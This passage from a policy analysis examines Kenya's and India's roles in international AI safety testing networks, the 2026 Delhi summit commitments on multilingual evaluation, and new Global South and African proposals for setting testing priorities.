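Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the network's launch in San Francisco. He expected the network to share knowledge and prevent fragmented governance that could hold back innovation, according to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report from the state broadcaster KBC. Mabonga, in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, quotes him as wanting the benefits of innovation to be "accessible to all nations". Neither report mentions Thigo naming a harm that Kenya wanted to test for. Both list the network's own topics, beginning with synthetic content.

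In April 2026, Stephen Isaboke, Kenya's principal secretary for broadcasting and telecommunications, spoke at the Connected Africa Summit about "AI weaponisation", by which he meant misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes (TechArena, *Kenya Outlines AI Governance Strategy as Concerns Over Misinformation Rise*, 2026). The government was adopting AI tools that detect manipulated content, tightening the rules for platforms, training its own communication officers and teaching digital skills to the public. Like most of India's projects, these measures are defences rather than tests of AI systems.

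Isaboke also said the government was investing in infrastructure and data for AI, but TechArena gives no amounts, so the speech doesn't show whether spending on deepfakes has grown since Kenya joined or how it compares with other spending.

The speech doesn't show who chose the priority either. Kenya had its own reasons to worry about fabricated media, since altered audio clips had circulated during its 2022 election. But synthetic content was also the first topic on the network's agenda in San Francisco, so the network may have encouraged Kenya's interest in deepfakes. A budget or work plan from before November 2024 would help settle this, because the clips alone don't show that officials had planned to test for fabricated media.

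Kenya's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy cannot show what the country's priorities were before it joined the network, because it covers 2025 to 2030, though officials may have started drafting it before joining. Isaboke described it as a framework for governing, developing and deploying AI, with regulation based on risk. The Communications Authority's sandbox might be better evidence, because it deals with deployment risk, while the network's exercises have mostly tested models. If officials planned the sandbox before the San Francisco meeting, it would show an independent Kenyan interest in deployment. Orembo calls the sandbox an encouraging first step but does not say when officials planned it.

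Kenya's government also wants more people to use AI. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, its ICT ministry joined Indian and Italian partners in a plan to deploy voice-based AI across Africa for farming, health, education and public services, according to The Economic Times' *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026). The partners intend to design for local languages and poor internet connections. The plan will give Kenya more systems to test, and most of the likely faults will be ones that users notice, such as a voice assistant misunderstanding a farmer.

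Thigo's speech in Delhi, 15 months after the launch, offers the clearest comparison over time. He called it unacceptable that the network had so few members from the countries that bear the brunt of AI, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He wanted safety to include bias, misinformation and damage to the environment, and said that a handful of institutions should not decide which harms come first. Because Thigo is Kenya's envoy, the speech suggests that membership had not pulled the country toward the larger members' priorities. The audience may explain some of the change, because in Delhi he was helping to launch a network for developing countries, while in San Francisco he had been a guest of the American government.

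### Has Kenya started work on catastrophic risks?

Thigo and Isaboke did not mention biological weapons or loss of control in these speeches, but that doesn't show that Kenya does no work on these risks. A ministry responsible for broadcasting would be unlikely to announce a study of pathogens, and a health laboratory or computer emergency team might never announce its studies. Kenyan staff helped analyse the network's cyber tests in 2025 and may have gained some expertise that the country can use at home.

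It is also unknown whether the cyber work displaced other tests. If the staff had been about to test a mobile money chatbot and never returned to it, the cyber work displaced that test, but if they had no other tests to run, it may have displaced nothing.

Even complete Kenyan records would leave the cause of any change uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kenya spent 5 per cent of its testing days on catastrophic risks before it joined the network and 20 per cent two years later. If a similar country outside the network went from 5 to 17 per cent over the same period, perhaps because its officials had read about the attack on Hugging Face, only three points of Kenya's 15-point rise could be attributed to membership. With only one country in each group, a new minister could easily account for those three points, or for all 15.

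India is a poor comparison for Kenya. It has a much larger technology industry, and the network influences it too, since India's planned institute is supposed to represent it there. Rwanda or Ghana would be closer to Kenya in size and income. Still, recent Indian statements, such as Shrivastava's call for guardrails, refer to frontier risks more directly than the Kenyan ones do.

Kenyan officials still talked about deepfakes and misinformation after the country joined, so membership does not always push these issues off a government's stated agenda. But one country's record cannot show that membership has no effect, or that the next member would respond in the same way.

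### What India got from hosting the summit

The Delhi summit was the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The series initially focused on the existential risks of frontier AI, broadened in Seoul and Paris, and centred on the technology's real-world impact in Delhi (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). India therefore had more influence over the agenda as a host than Kenya has shown as a member, though only for one summit.

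The network also met in Delhi. Its members planned to compare lessons, try out their methods on real-world uses and agree priorities for the next phase of their work, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is unclear what they agreed, or whether Indian officials took part. At the network's next meeting, in Seoul, members discussed evaluation tools and the difficulty of testing agents (AISI, 2026). These are again questions of method, so they give no clear sign that the Delhi meeting ranked harms.

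The summit declaration gives a testing institute little guidance. The full text, reproduced in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), does not require any testing and names no harm to test for. On security, the participants recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed. China and the United States were both signatories, and they probably would not have signed if the text had required them to open their companies' models to inspection.

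The declaration refers to a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. A small institute could save months by starting with another country's test of a health chatbot, though its staff would still have to check whether the test made sense locally. Whoever maintained the collection would also have some influence over which harms were easy to test for. If it held 40 tools for detecting toxic English and none for mobile money fraud, institutes would tend to test for toxic English.

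### The companies' promise to test in more languages

The Indian government got more from the companies than from other governments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as one of the summit's tangible results. Companies promised to help analyse how people use AI and to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that, under the second promise, they are to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for neglected languages. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

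Both promises are voluntary. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the second a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate English medical questions into Hindi and report its chatbot's score. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in many Western countries, so the translated set might include few of the questions Indian patients ask about it. The company would then have kept its promise without learning whether its chatbot gives good advice on a major disease in India.

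It is harder to establish whether companies have carried out the second promise. The day after the announcement, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said she looked forward to carrying it out. She gave Samiksha as an example of the careful, community-led testing she wanted to expand. Community health workers in India helped design Samiksha, and told the developers which words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be. But Samiksha already existed when Microsoft signed, so it was not a result of signing.

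Two later publications describe unfinished work. In April, Bhatia and colleagues were still setting out what companies would need to do, including periodically publishing detailed results and allowing independent evaluation. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body for frontier developers, called multilingual coverage limited. Neither publication cites a test that a company ran because of the Delhi commitments. Convincing evidence would be a company's results for a named model in each language, along with results showing that a later version did better where the first had failed.

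### Local languages and biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum cites the commitments to argue for testing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks in more languages, a use that many people at the summit may not have had in mind. The reasoning is sound, because people who want to cause harm do not all write in English, and some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages. Local rules also matter. If a country doesn't control who can buy biological materials, an answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere could give an attacker there real help.

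The brief also calls government institutes natural partners for writing such tests, because they can provide secure facilities and bring together native speakers with the right expertise. A Kenyan or Indian institute might welcome the invitation and any money that came with it. But people who know both virology and Swahili are scarce, and an institute that assigned them to a pathogen test might have nobody left to check a clinic's translation software. A developing country could therefore win support for testing in its own language, but find that larger partners wanted those tests to serve their existing priorities.

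This would not displace national priorities if the partners paid for additional staff. Someone who thinks pathogens are the greater danger also wouldn't consider it a bad result. Both depend on who pays and who chooses the questions, so a small institute should settle those terms before it lends its linguists.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can test AI systems thoroughly in all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It suggests full testing for one tier of languages, basic testing for a second and a minimum level of safety for a third. Developers would choose the top tier by criteria such as the number of speakers and the presence of people likely to misuse AI. These criteria are sensible for testing weapons risks but would work less well for medical advice, because a language with few speakers and no known risk of misuse may still have patients who cannot read English.

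### American interests, inside and outside the network

Three days before the summit week began in Delhi, the American institute announced that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science, according to NIST. Every government presumably does this, and it would be unremarkable for Kenya's envoy to announce the same about Kenyan interests.

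In the same announcement, the institute observed that the preliminary consensus the members reached in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The network's guidance of July 2026 then built on an American document, so the institute influenced how all the members would test by writing a text that others could start from. Writing a first draft costs far less than running models, though it needs people with time to write.

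Staying outside the network has not kept India away from American influence. *India joins Pax Silica as Trump insists 'nothing changes' in trade deal* (Combs, 2026) reports that at the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that seeks to strengthen supply chains for technology and AI. The US State Department said the two countries had also agreed on a less regulatory approach to AI and were "doubling down on free enterprise". This is the American account, and it concerns regulation rather than testing. Even so, light regulation could affect an Indian testing institute more than network membership would, because the institute would need regulators to act on its results.

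### A research network for the Global South

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began in Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a session where it was listed as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its founding partners are research and civil society groups rather than governments: Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many developing countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon and that local groups could find risks that laboratory tests miss.

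Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman might tell an advice service that her waters have broken. Translated literally from the local language, her message says that she has thrown away water. A model that interprets it literally would miss that she needs to go to a clinic. A Malawian midwife could easily write a test question about this that a British cyber expert would probably never think of.

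Aneja announced five flagship projects for the network's first year.

| Project | Named partners | Does it test AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for multilingual AI | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Yes |
| A classification of gender harms, for use in reporting incidents | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | No |
| Support for public procurement | None named | No, but buyers could use test results |
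| Better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on labour markets | ITS Rio | Partly |
| Evaluation of AI tools for doctors and other health workers | None named | Yes |

The partners chose these subjects themselves, so they have the authority to set the testing framework, which Kenya has lacked in joint exercises. None of the projects is mainly about fraud, and none is about biological, cyber or autonomy risks. The work on gender harms might cover sexual deepfakes. The network is therefore not a developing-country version of the British institute, and its programme does not include all the present harms that governments say they care about.

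The network's funding is harder to trace. The speakers at the launch did not name a funder. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission offered "all necessary support" without giving an amount. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the network's founders, lists Google, Meta, the Gates Foundation and the German development agency GIZ among its research partners, but that does not mean they fund the network. If developers did pay, the network would need published rules to stop them from choosing the tests or delaying the publication of bad results.

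By about June, the network had produced plans and advocacy rather than test results. Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) announced a Global South AI Safety Report. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. It had also asked the UN Dialogue to support independent evaluation and safety work designed for local conditions. Four months is too short to judge five research projects, and the 2027 report will be a fairer test.

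The report is also limited evidence that Kenya influenced the network. At the launch in February, Thigo, a Kenyan official, suggested publishing a Global South AI Safety Report with a broad definition of safety. Three months later the network announced one under that name. Aneja's group may already have had the idea, since she said the regional branches he suggested were already planned. Even so, there is no equally clear case from Kenya's time in the international network of institutes, although a proposal made in a closed meeting would not be visible.

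### An African institute and the United Nations

The African Union institute that Orembo proposes would have a stronger claim to speak for governments. She would build it on the Union's existing Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy, but she does not name a funder, a host country or a first set of tests. A charter would have to establish who chooses what to test. If 54 governments had to agree, they might readily approve tests of medical translation but never agree to examine police cameras.

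A regional institute would also have to test systems in many languages. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the Delhi launch that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane is working on 50. Even Swahili would need more than one test, because people in Nairobi speak it differently from people in Mombasa. The hub planned its own benchmarking project for 2026. The institute could start with such work instead of waiting for its own laboratory.

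The UN Dialogue includes far more countries than any testing network, but it doesn't run or commission tests. So far it has produced a first meeting and a co-chairs' summary. Orembo thinks the Dialogue showed limited capacity amid broad, competing agendas, and expects its secretariat to rely on outside groups for background work before the next session. That gives groups with finished research a chance to influence the discussion. Error rates for 12 African languages would probably help a delegation more than a complaint about exclusion.

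Other UN programmes offer training and practical help. Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT, 2026) reports that it is a founding member of a network for developing AI skills, which started in Geneva on 5 July 2026. India is one of ten pilot countries in a lab run with the UN's telecommunications agency. Participants at a workshop on 9 October discussed what a sandbox would need to check fairness, robustness and safety before systems spread (IANS, *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap*, 2026). They had not yet tested anything there.

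| Route | Who pays | Who sets the tests | Output by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global South Network | No funder named at the launch; IndiaAI Mission promised support | The partner groups | A UN submission and plans for a 2027 report |
| African Union institute | No funder named | Undecided | A proposal |
| UN Dialogue | The UN organises it; no testing budget announced | Nobody, as it sets no tests | A first session and a summary |

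Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras complained at the Delhi launch that there were already too many of these initiatives. He mentioned others in Africa, China and the UN, and wondered how many networks a donor such as the Gates Foundation would want to fund. If five networks each hired a director and an events team, there might be no money left to hire testers.

### Control without access

Supporters of separate bodies argue mainly that these give countries more control over testing. Thigo said in Delhi that benchmarks are not neutral, because the people who write them decide which risks count and what safe performance means. A country that joins an existing network has to persuade nine other members before it can change a joint test. A group of Malawian midwives and engineers could start testing a maternal health service next month, using their own definition of failure.

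The counterargument is that control is of little use if testers cannot access the models or make anyone fix them. Orembo wants an African institute, but she warns that countries outside the network give up the chance to shape the safety agenda and to test foreign systems. Losing that access is serious for tests on pathogens, because a developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, to a group it has never met.

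But membership doesn't guarantee that access. Thigo, speaking as a member's representative, complained that many evaluators he knew had to work from the outside, without enough computing power or people trained to attack models. This is less of a problem when testing for present harms, because the midwives can use the service as any patient would and download an open model if they want a comparison.

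Bhatia and colleagues point out that independent researchers can face legal threats from companies, and that some access schemes let the companies pick their evaluators. They want protections like those that already exist for people who look for security flaws in ordinary software. A government could include a right to test in its contracts, so that a supplier who sold a chatbot to a health ministry could not sue a university for testing it.

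Influencing developers is harder. Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that there was "no penalty of not being safe", and that companies would not give safety enough attention until there was one. Aneja proposed using procurement to put pressure on them. A $2 million contract matters little to a company the size of Microsoft, but it could be half the yearly income of a Nairobi firm that builds chatbots on a larger company's model. That firm would have good reason to fix the problem with the message about broken waters. It could not retrain the underlying model, but it might add an instruction or send such messages to a nurse.

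Large developers also need local testers. Crampton said that Microsoft wanted community-led evaluation in thousands of languages and had to repeat it as models changed, which no company can do from its headquarters. A network that controlled good tests in 50 languages could ask for model access in exchange for running them. It would have to keep some questions secret, or a company could train on them and would no longer need the network.

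Ravindran's original idea was for the new network to join the international one and represent countries that have no institute. Its partners could then choose the harms, write the tests, and ask the larger institutes to run any tests that require special access. The plan needs a member willing to put the tests on the agenda. Kenya is the obvious candidate, but not necessarily the only one. If Thigo is right that the global north of AI consists of two countries and a few companies, Canada and France may also have reasons to want other people to choose the tests.
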